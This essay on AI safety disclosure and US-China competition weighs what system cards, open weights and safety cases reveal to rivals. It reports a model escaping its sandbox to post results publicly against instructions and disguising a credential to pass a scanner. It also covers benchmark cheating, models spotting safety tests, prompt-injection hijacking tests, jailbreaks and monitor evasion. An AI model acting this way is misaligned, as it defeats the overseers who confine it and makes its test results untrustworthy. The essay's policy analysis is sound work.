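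The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory has tested about 20 Chinese and Western models for a roughly 100-page safety assessment. Import AI noted that the assessment's concerns and findings resembled those of Western laboratories. In July 2026 Concordia AI launched the second version of a platform that monitors frontier risks, and AI Safety in China (2026) reported that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. China clearly has expertise in dangerous-capability testing, but its developers publish few such tests of their own new models.

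Foreign testers can fill much of this gap because many of the strongest Chinese models have open weights. Meinhardt and colleagues describe Alibaba's Qwen models as widely used by developers around the world. Releasing weights also has an industrial purpose. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that open models spread AI cheaply through factories, logistics networks and robotics.

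Anyone with enough hardware can download an open-weight model, strip out its refusals, fine-tune it for hacking and measure the result. Britain's AISI did not go that far with Zhipu's GLM-5.2, but it still placed the model four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills. The US institute, CAISI, tested the same model's resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in an email, calendar event or document that an AI agent reads. It tried 31 publicly known attacks and used the best one for each scenario. Zhipu had reported no results on agent security.

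An independent comparison also found poor behaviour in both American and Chinese models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker that Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, launched in December to run 17 benchmarks on models from both countries. Open models from China's Zhipu and Moonshot were among the worst for cheating to get a good score, but so were Nvidia's, and Google DeepMind's closed Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of scenarios.

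The table compares what outsiders can learn about each side.

| | Leading US developers | Chinese open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities of a released model | The developer's own results, and outside tests that safeguards limit | Little from the developer, but anyone can test the model without its safeguards |
| Size and architecture | Mostly secret | Visible to anyone who downloads the model |
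| When the information arrives | By release day, sometimes earlier | Weeks or months after release |
| Internal models | Some results, from risk reports and outside evaluators | Almost nothing |

American developers publish test results and keep their models closed, while many Chinese developers release their models' weights and publish few test results. A released model's weights are more useful to a competitor than any system card. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture even from METR, but anyone can look up GLM-5.2's.

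Outside testing has weaknesses, though. A test after release can't prevent harm from a model that people have already downloaded. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports this problem in Chinese models tested by Neo Research, although Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored highest for recognising tests, at nearly 80%. The developer is better placed to investigate because it knows how it trained the model.

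Chinese developers may also stop releasing open weights. According to a German warning in May 2026, some Chinese companies had stopped updating their open models. Zhipu and Moonshot have released strong open models since then, so not all Chinese developers have stopped, but they would be most likely to withhold the most dangerous models. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes three possible outcomes for a Chinese model as capable as Mythos. The developer could release it with little interference, the government could give access first to ministries and trusted companies, or the model could stay inside laboratories and ministries while the rest of the world heard only rumours. Foreign testers could measure the model independently only in the first case.

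### What American developers give away

The case for publishing less starts from the value of the US lead over Chinese developers. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, any publication that saves a Chinese developer time weakens that defence.

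System cards for models on sale save a Chinese developer little time, but reports on internal models can reveal more, for example that automated research is speeding up Anthropic's work. No Chinese company publishes similar reports, so American officials can't tell from public documents whether the same is happening at Alibaba or DeepSeek. The complaint that US developers give rivals free intelligence is therefore justified for reports on internal models.

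A shortage of computing power affects how much a Chinese developer can do with the information. Bessent described Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, as the most advanced that China can buy under licence, and in mid-November the US Commerce Department moved to limit Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad. A developer with few chips may be unable to act on the news that a very large training run worked, but it would benefit more than a developer with many chips from learning which experiments to skip. That is a good reason to keep the causes of Anthropic's acceleration secret, but a weaker reason to hide that the acceleration happened.

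Published results also give rivals a target, as Mythos did for the security company 360. But products set targets too, as ChatGPT did, and public leaderboards rank the models on sale. To remove the target, an American developer would have to hide its products, which no company can afford to do for long.

### What would be lost by stopping

American developers can't legally stop publishing altogether, because California requires summaries of their risk assessments and New York soon will. They can still choose how much detail to include and what to publish about internal models. A company could even publish a very thin summary, citing competition with China under the laws' exceptions for trade secrets and national security.

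The strongest reason for US developers to keep publishing is accountability at home. An American company's customers, employees, legislators and neighbours bear much of the risk from its models, and a weak safeguard at OpenAI is no less dangerous to them because Chinese developers publish little. Companies could give regulators the details confidentially, but the public would then have to rely on the regulators' word.

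Published results also give defenders time to prepare. If open Chinese models follow closed American ones after four to seven months, an American cyber result is an early forecast of what criminals will be able to download. That lag would put an open model with skills similar to those in the April 2026 Mythos Preview card between August and November. In October, Epoch AI still placed the best Chinese open model level with closed models from early in the year, so defenders have had at least six months. The estimated lag, which was measured on short tasks, turned out to be too short for this jump.

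It is less clear how much defenders gained from published scores. Project Glasswing's partners fixed software because Anthropic gave them the model. A hospital that read the model card had no such help, though it could still use the card to argue for money to patch faster. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported a June warning from leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, that models were only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios blamed slow preparation partly on confusion over how to measure AI risk. Detailed public results are one of the few ways to reduce that confusion, especially when a government tester can repeat the tests on Chinese models.

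Less evidence supports the hope that American openness will set an example. System cards have been common in the United States for several years, but few Chinese companies have adopted the practice. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's index, Zhipu's overall grade fell from D to D-, DeepSeek's fell from D to F, and Alibaba's stayed at D-.

Chinese developers do sometimes publish results that outsiders can use against them. *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, a China Media Project essay that is otherwise critical of Chinese practice, cites DeepSeek's technical papers, which reported that its model was up to three times as easy to jailbreak as comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek claimed that a separate control system solved the problem, but China Media Project's researchers got dangerous instructions out of DeepSeek's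 website within minutes.

American practice may have influenced Chinese researchers and standards writers more than Chinese companies. The Shanghai laboratory's assessment, Concordia AI's thresholds and the September framework's concern that evaluators might be deceived all use ideas that also appear in American system cards. Chinese scientists could have reached these ideas independently, since the risks are the same everywhere. If the influence is real, it depends on American developers publishing their methods and reasoning, and exact scores add little.

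Openness might also make American negotiators more credible. The US government is in a better position to ask China to test its models before release if American companies visibly test theirs. But Chinese officials can doubt American disclosures because American companies profit from making their models sound dangerous. Each side can also plausibly claim to be the more open one, and the founder of 360 has complained of "one-way transparency" over Mythos.

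### Four options

US developers could respond to this asymmetry in at least four ways. The second column lists what Chinese rivals would no longer learn under each option, and the third lists the drawbacks.

| Option | What Chinese rivals lose | What others lose |
|---|---|---|
| Continue as now | Nothing | Nothing |
| Publish coarser results | The exact size of the lead | The means to check close judgements |
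| Publish later | Early notice of large jumps | Part of their warning time |
| Make detail conditional on reciprocity | Detail, until Chinese developers publish | The same detail, for as long as China refuses |

Delaying publication does the most harm where the danger is most immediate. If defenders have four to seven months before an open model catches up, a three-month delay leaves them one to four months. Publishing less precise results does less harm, because a defender rarely needs to know whether a model solved 86 or 95 challenges.

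Reciprocity is the hardest option to make work, though it sounds the fairest. Publications are open to everybody, so a company can't withhold results from Chinese developers without also withholding them from Americans. The threat to withhold results is also weak. For example, a Chinese developer that values an American company's detailed results at 3 and expects to lose 5 by publishing its own will refuse the trade. Results on internal models may be worth more to it, but both sides would also lose more by publishing them.

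A trade of disclosures would also be odd, because Chinese developers that release their weights have already revealed more about those models than a system card contains. American companies lack information about unreleased Chinese models, and they would have no way to verify any they received. Secure enclaves might eventually help with verification, if Chinese developers were willing to trust American hardware.

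When OpenAI published its models' perplexity figures, it called on other developers to do the same and proposed the measure as a way of pacing development, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. Because OpenAI published its own figures without waiting for its rivals, the public loses nothing if they ignore the call.

On balance, American developers should keep publishing detailed results for models that anyone can use, since Chinese rivals gain little from them and American readers gain a lot. For restricted models, they should publish cyber results early enough to warn defenders but leave out the techniques. They should be more cautious with internal models, publishing a rounded result and a clear verdict and giving the evidence only to officials and outside evaluators. That would keep most of the useful information from a competitor short of chips. This judgement depends on harms that nobody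 has measured. It would change if Chinese developers stopped releasing weights, because American testers could then no longer examine Chinese models independently, or if evidence showed that published scores speed up Chinese projects.

### What the US–China dialogue offers

Governments can exchange information in confidence, which companies can't do by publishing. On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The Trump administration calls the talks a "super intelligence" dialogue (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that China calls the subject AI. Neither statement mentions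 test results or publication.

Bessent was more specific on 10 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (Straits Times, 2026) reports that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Rivals can sensibly discuss this because a government can explain how it checks whether a model refuses to cooperate with a test, or who counts as a novice in a biology trial, without revealing any company's score. Elicitation techniques would be harder to share because they can also make a model more dangerous.

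Warnings sent through the incident channel would reveal information about AI capabilities, even if the sender didn't want them to. If the United States had used such a channel to warn China about the Hugging Face attack, it would have had to explain that hundreds of AI agents could organise a break-in. Each government would therefore be tempted to wait until an incident was public. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither side has said who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert.

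Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main reported result on AI was an agreement, which Bessent described to CNBC the next day, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. Trump also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which Trump said that both leaders want regulations. No public account of an exchange on testing seems to have appeared by early December.

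The talks also have a practical problem because China's nearest counterpart to CAISI, which tests models for the United States, was not built to do so. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association as a network of existing institutions that mainly represents the country abroad. As of June 2025, the association did not appear to be set up to test frontier models independently. CAICT or the Shanghai laboratory could supply the technical staff.

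The most promising subject is misuse by third parties. The Asia Society's account of the Shanghai conference suggests that proposals about AI escaping human control are unlikely to persuade Chinese officials, but that offers of help against cyber, biological and chemical misuse may do better. Neither government wants criminals to have a model that writes exploits, whichever country developed it.

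CAISI and a Chinese institute could usefully start by running the same cyber and biology tests on the same open-weight models, such as Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and one of Nvidia's, and comparing results privately. Neither side would have to reveal a secret model, and any disagreement in the scores would show where their methods differ. The two sides could raise the idea in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

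## Which safety claims can be made without revealing capability?

A developer can publish part of a safety report and withhold the rest, because some of the safety claims in a system card depend on far fewer facts about capability than others.

Whether a safety claim reveals capability depends on the argument behind it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments for a safety case. A developer can argue that its system couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting (inability) or that measures such as monitoring would prevent one (control). It can also concede that the system could do great harm but argue that it reliably behaves as intended (trustworthiness), or rely on credible AI advisers that judge the system safe (deference).

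Developers also make claims about the security of a model's weights and report incidents. The table gives a published example of each claim and separates statements a rival could use from those that would be of little use to it. The incident comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The other examples come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model released in July 2026. The sorting is a judgement.

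| Claim | Capability fact it needs | A rival could use | A rival could hardly use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can't do it | How far the model got, and where it failed | Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on automated biology tests, but got stuck checking its own work in a 24-hour project | The definition of the CB-2 threshold |
| Safeguards stop misuse | A rough level of danger | Opus 5 is broadly more capable than Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic already treated as having reached CB-1 | Anthropic uses real-time classifiers, access controls and a bug bounty |
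| The model doesn't tend to do it | Whether the model could fake good behaviour | Opus 5's covert abilities don't lower Anthropic's confidence in its assessment | Monitors caught attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions |
| The weights are secure | Almost none | Nothing | Anthropic has security controls against theft of the weights |
| Something went wrong | What the model did | An OpenAI model found a hole in its test environment in an hour, while earlier models gave up | OpenAI paused access and began monitoring whole sessions |

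### What each claim gives away

An inability claim is a statement about capability, so a developer can't support it without describing what the model can do. Clymer and colleagues set out the usual steps. A red team lists ways users or the model itself could cause a catastrophe, then designs simpler tasks that those plans would require. The developer fine-tunes the model on the tasks, shows that it still fails, and argues that attackers won't find much better ways to elicit the capability. To check the argument, a reader needs to know the tasks, the scores and the elicitation methods, which is the same information rivals want.

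When Anthropic claimed that Opus 5 falls short of CB-2, its threshold for help with new biological and chemical weapons, it revealed Opus 5's scores and also that Mythos 5, a more restricted model, could complete a task Opus 5 could not. In one test, models designed RNA sequences after studying a small set of measurements. Anthropic reports that Opus 5's average beat the 75th percentile of 57 skilled human participants, and that one of its eight attempts beat the best participant at predicting how the strongest sequences would perform. Opus 5 roughly matched Mythos 5 on such tests, so Anthropic relied partly on a small experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. One run of an early Opus 5 produced 17 unranked designs, and another produced none and went silent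 for its last eight hours.

A developer can support a claim that its safeguards stop misuse with only a rough estimate of how dangerous the model is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year try to misuse a model and the safeguards stop 99% of them. If one in 100 of the remaining ten succeeds with the model's help, the expected number of disasters is 0.1 a year. If one in ten succeeds, it is one a year. An overseer has to know which of these rates is closer to the truth, but the difference between 10% and 11% would hardly change the overseer's judgment. Publishing some details of safeguards can also help rivals make their products safer. For example, Opus 5 will look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, where attackers more often need to look, and a rival could copy this rule.

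A developer reveals more when it claims that its controls would hold against the model itself, because that claim depends on how good the model is at evading them. Anthropic's card includes two benchmarks of that ability. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) connects safeguards with capability even more closely, putting external controls and the model's own limits in one "capability-oriented" class. One of its examples uses refusal training to support the claim that a system is "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified or used". This argument is weak because fine-tuning can remove refusals. A developer that announces only that its product can't write exploits tells rivals little about the underlying model, but overseers may mistake the announcement for a claim that the model itself lacks the ability.

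Evidence about what a model tends to do looks more promising. A rival learns almost nothing about the model's skill from the 0.01% figure. But a model that recognises a test could behave well only during it, as Shevlane and colleagues warned, so the developer also has to argue that the model couldn't fake the result. In its sabotage report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied partly on its belief that the model wasn't good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. Its claim about behaviour therefore depended partly on a claim about inability, which will get harder to make as models improve.

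Claims about weight security need to reveal the least about capability. Whatever its models can do, a developer could announce that two people must approve every change to its systems, a measure Shevlane and colleagues suggested. Detailed descriptions of security measures would mainly help thieves, though a thief might work for a rival. But the reason for a security measure can reveal capability. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI linked its work on stronger monitoring and containment to preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. Rivals could learn much more from that explanation than from the measures themselves.

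Incident reports describe models using their capabilities. OpenAI asked a model built for long autonomous work to enter a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better schedule for the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step. OpenAI had told it to post the results only on the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. After an hour, the model found a hole in its sandbox, the sealed environment it was working in, and posted the results on GitHub.

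OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had seen it. Six successive record submissions, which cut the number of steps from 3,030 to 2,890, cite the method OpenAI's model used. Claude Opus 4.7, a competitor's model, produced one of them during a test by the company Prime Intellect. The incident leaked the method, and OpenAI's account also revealed how long its model took to escape and how the model's predecessors had behaved.

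### Would sharing only alignment results work?

In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues sketched a rough reporting policy that relies on alignment evaluations, which test whether a model tends to misbehave, and limits reports of dangerous capabilities to a few high thresholds. A developer would outline its training and give more detail only if necessary, particularly if a certain class of methods was causing the problem.

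The proposal works well for simple tests. For example, one early test asked a model whether it objected to being shut down, a question almost any chatbot can answer. Developers can also describe how they train a model to behave. Charnock and colleagues point out that such descriptions generally don't reveal specific vulnerabilities, while details of monitors and classifiers might.

Simple tests are also the least informative about safety. As Shevlane and colleagues noted, a model may give the right answer about shutdown and still misbehave when it has a real opportunity. Testers can learn whether it would only by giving it an opportunity it is able to take. OpenAI's earlier models stopped when they hit a barrier, so nobody could tell whether they would have used a way through. The newer model could find one, and OpenAI discovered the safety problem and the capability at the same time.

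In long autonomous tasks, good safety results therefore reveal less about a model's capability than bad ones. A report that a model left its sandbox shows that it could, while a report that it never tried is compatible with any level of skill. Under the proposal, developers would mainly report problems, so they would exchange the more revealing kind of result.

Developers could remove some of the capability information before sharing. OpenAI's post contains lessons that another developer could act on without knowing about the hour or the contest, or how capable the model was. OpenAI's models got worse at remembering instructions during long sessions. Approval systems that checked one action at a time missed plans spread over many steps, as when the model disguised a credential to get past a scanner. Tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in later use.

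Even these lessons have competitive value. OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions better, and it stayed aligned for longer. A rival that did the same would probably get a safer and more useful agent. That seems acceptable, since the public would benefit from the rival's safer agent too.

The cause of the problem is harder to share. OpenAI blamed the model's persistence, which also made it useful for long tasks. Warning competitors properly would mean telling them what kind of training produces persistence, and Shevlane and colleagues would allow more detail in that case. The proposal works for simple tests, clean results and many remedies, but not for serious failures in long tasks.

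### From "it can't" to "we stop it"

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would rely on inability arguments at first, because the methods were relatively well established. It predicted they would need other arguments once models crossed dangerous thresholds. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move from inability arguments to control arguments, then to trustworthiness and eventually to deference.

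For known biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic already applies safeguards without establishing whether the model reaches the relevant capability threshold. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic writes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether the model reaches CB-1, its threshold for help with such weapons. It also writes that where mitigations are already in place, determining exactly whether a model has crossed a threshold is "less consequential", and that it may discuss the question in less detail.

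Exact scores then add little to the public case. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on a virology test where experts averaged 0.221 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. If Anthropic had published only that Opus 5 scored well above the experts, its reasons for applying the safeguards would have been just as strong, and rivals could not have compared the score with Mythos 5's. Overseers lose the least from less precise reporting in cases like this, when the developer has already accepted the stricter rules.

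The shift only moves inability claims up to the next threshold. Anthropic no longer argues that its best models can't help with known weapons, but it still has to argue that they can't do what CB-2 describes, and the evidence for that concerns the most advanced work its models can do. Frontier scores are therefore as important as before, and they are the scores rivals most want.

Later safety arguments could also reveal capability again. A developer that relied on AI advisers would have to show that the advisers judge safety at least as reliably as human decision-makers, which would be a remarkable claim about their capability.

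The replacement evidence is also weaker. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI*, control, trustworthiness and deference arguments lacked well-established methods, and nobody had tested them under real conditions. Models will probably be more dangerous by the time developers depend on these arguments.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI safety cases that developers write after building a system to argue that it shows no dangerous capabilities. In established industries, engineers use the safety case throughout a system's life to reduce hazards. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes the usual practice as listing the hazards, then showing that the measures against each are sufficient.

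One branch of a safety case about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, relied on the claim that a model without stealth and awareness of its situation couldn't cause harm this way. But it didn't show that every route to harm requires those abilities. The complete case fixed this by listing the routes and adding controls. A public safety case built this way would contain more about hazards and safeguards and fewer scores, though readers would still need a rough idea of the danger to judge whether a safeguard was sufficient.

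### Do outsiders need the scores?

Outsiders might accept less detail about a model's capabilities if they could trust its developer to judge correctly whether it crosses a threshold and to choose suitable safeguards. Several authors think outsiders need evidence to check those decisions themselves. Charnock and colleagues want developers to publish benchmark results for internal models, because a sudden jump can warn of new risks, and misalignment scores, so that outsiders can check whether the safeguards are appropriate. Clymer and colleagues propose that regulators review a "risk case" alongside each safety case, putting the system "on trial". Writing a good risk case would require more information than a one-line verdict.

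Published detail has already allowed this kind of challenge. Anthropic cited the failed protein experiments as evidence of Opus 5's limits. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi replied that no smart user would let a model sit idle for eight hours in a $10,000 project, and argued that what matters is what a smart user can get out of the model. He may underestimate how hard the problem was to fix, but he could make this objection only because Anthropic had described the experiment.

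The post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* questions an argument that depends entirely on a capability ranking. Anthropic prepared no new risk report for Opus 4.8 because, according to the model's card, it "does not advance the capability frontier" beyond Mythos Preview. If that ranking were wrong, the model might have needed a fresh assessment. The post concludes that some of the card's reassurance goes further than its evidence, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

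Brundage and colleagues take a position between these critics and developers that would rather publish less. They accept that companies have legitimate reasons to keep many details confidential, but they want independent audits because public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test or whether a company softened a negative finding. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends a "trust but verify" approach that combines public information with independent checks.

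The case for publishing scores, or at least showing them to auditors, seems strongest when a developer claims its model is below the threshold, because a developer that wants to avoid expensive safeguards has a reason to underrate the model. If it instead places the model above the threshold and applies the safeguards, a mistake about the exact score does less harm. Scores still matter above the threshold, because safeguards designed for a model just above it may be too weak for one far beyond it.

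Outsiders also need numbers about the safeguards, and publishing those usually does less harm to the developer's competitive position. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier sessions with its new monitoring, it reported that the system caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that the ones it missed were of low severity, but it gave no rates. If it had published the catch rate before and after the change, overseers would have learned much more, and rivals hardly anything about the model's skill.

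### Can the two kinds of information be separated at all?

Some safety claims can't be made without revealing capability. Claims about automated AI research are the clearest example, as METR's assessment of Anthropic showed. Anthropic said it placed Opus 5 below its threshold for AI research because it saw no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress attributable to AI, and because the model wasn't close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. Both statements are useful to a rival, but vaguer ones would leave overseers unable to tell how close the model was to the threshold. Reports of serious incidents have a similar problem, since a developer can't explain why an escape mattered without revealing that the model could escape.

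Not every safety claim reveals how capable a model is. A developer can describe its rules for who may use an internal model, or how staff can report concerns, without publishing test results. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's disclosure that it set aside 24 hours to test Mythos Preview's alignment before wide internal use. Anthropic could have announced the same testing period for a much weaker model.

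Safety claims that reveal nothing about a model's capabilities can still affect competitors. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer might cite a rival's weaker governance to justify not improving its own. If so, publishing a thin set of rules could make other companies less careful.

The level of detail in a report can also reveal capability. Charnock and colleagues discuss a proposal to match the detail of each report on internal models to the increase in capability or risk since the last one. This would save work in quarters when little had changed, because the developer could mostly reaffirm its earlier safety case. But a rival that saw a short report followed by a very long one would have reason to suspect a jump in capability, even if the developer had redacted every score. The developer could prevent this by making every report equally detailed, but it would then have to do the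 work the proposal was meant to save.
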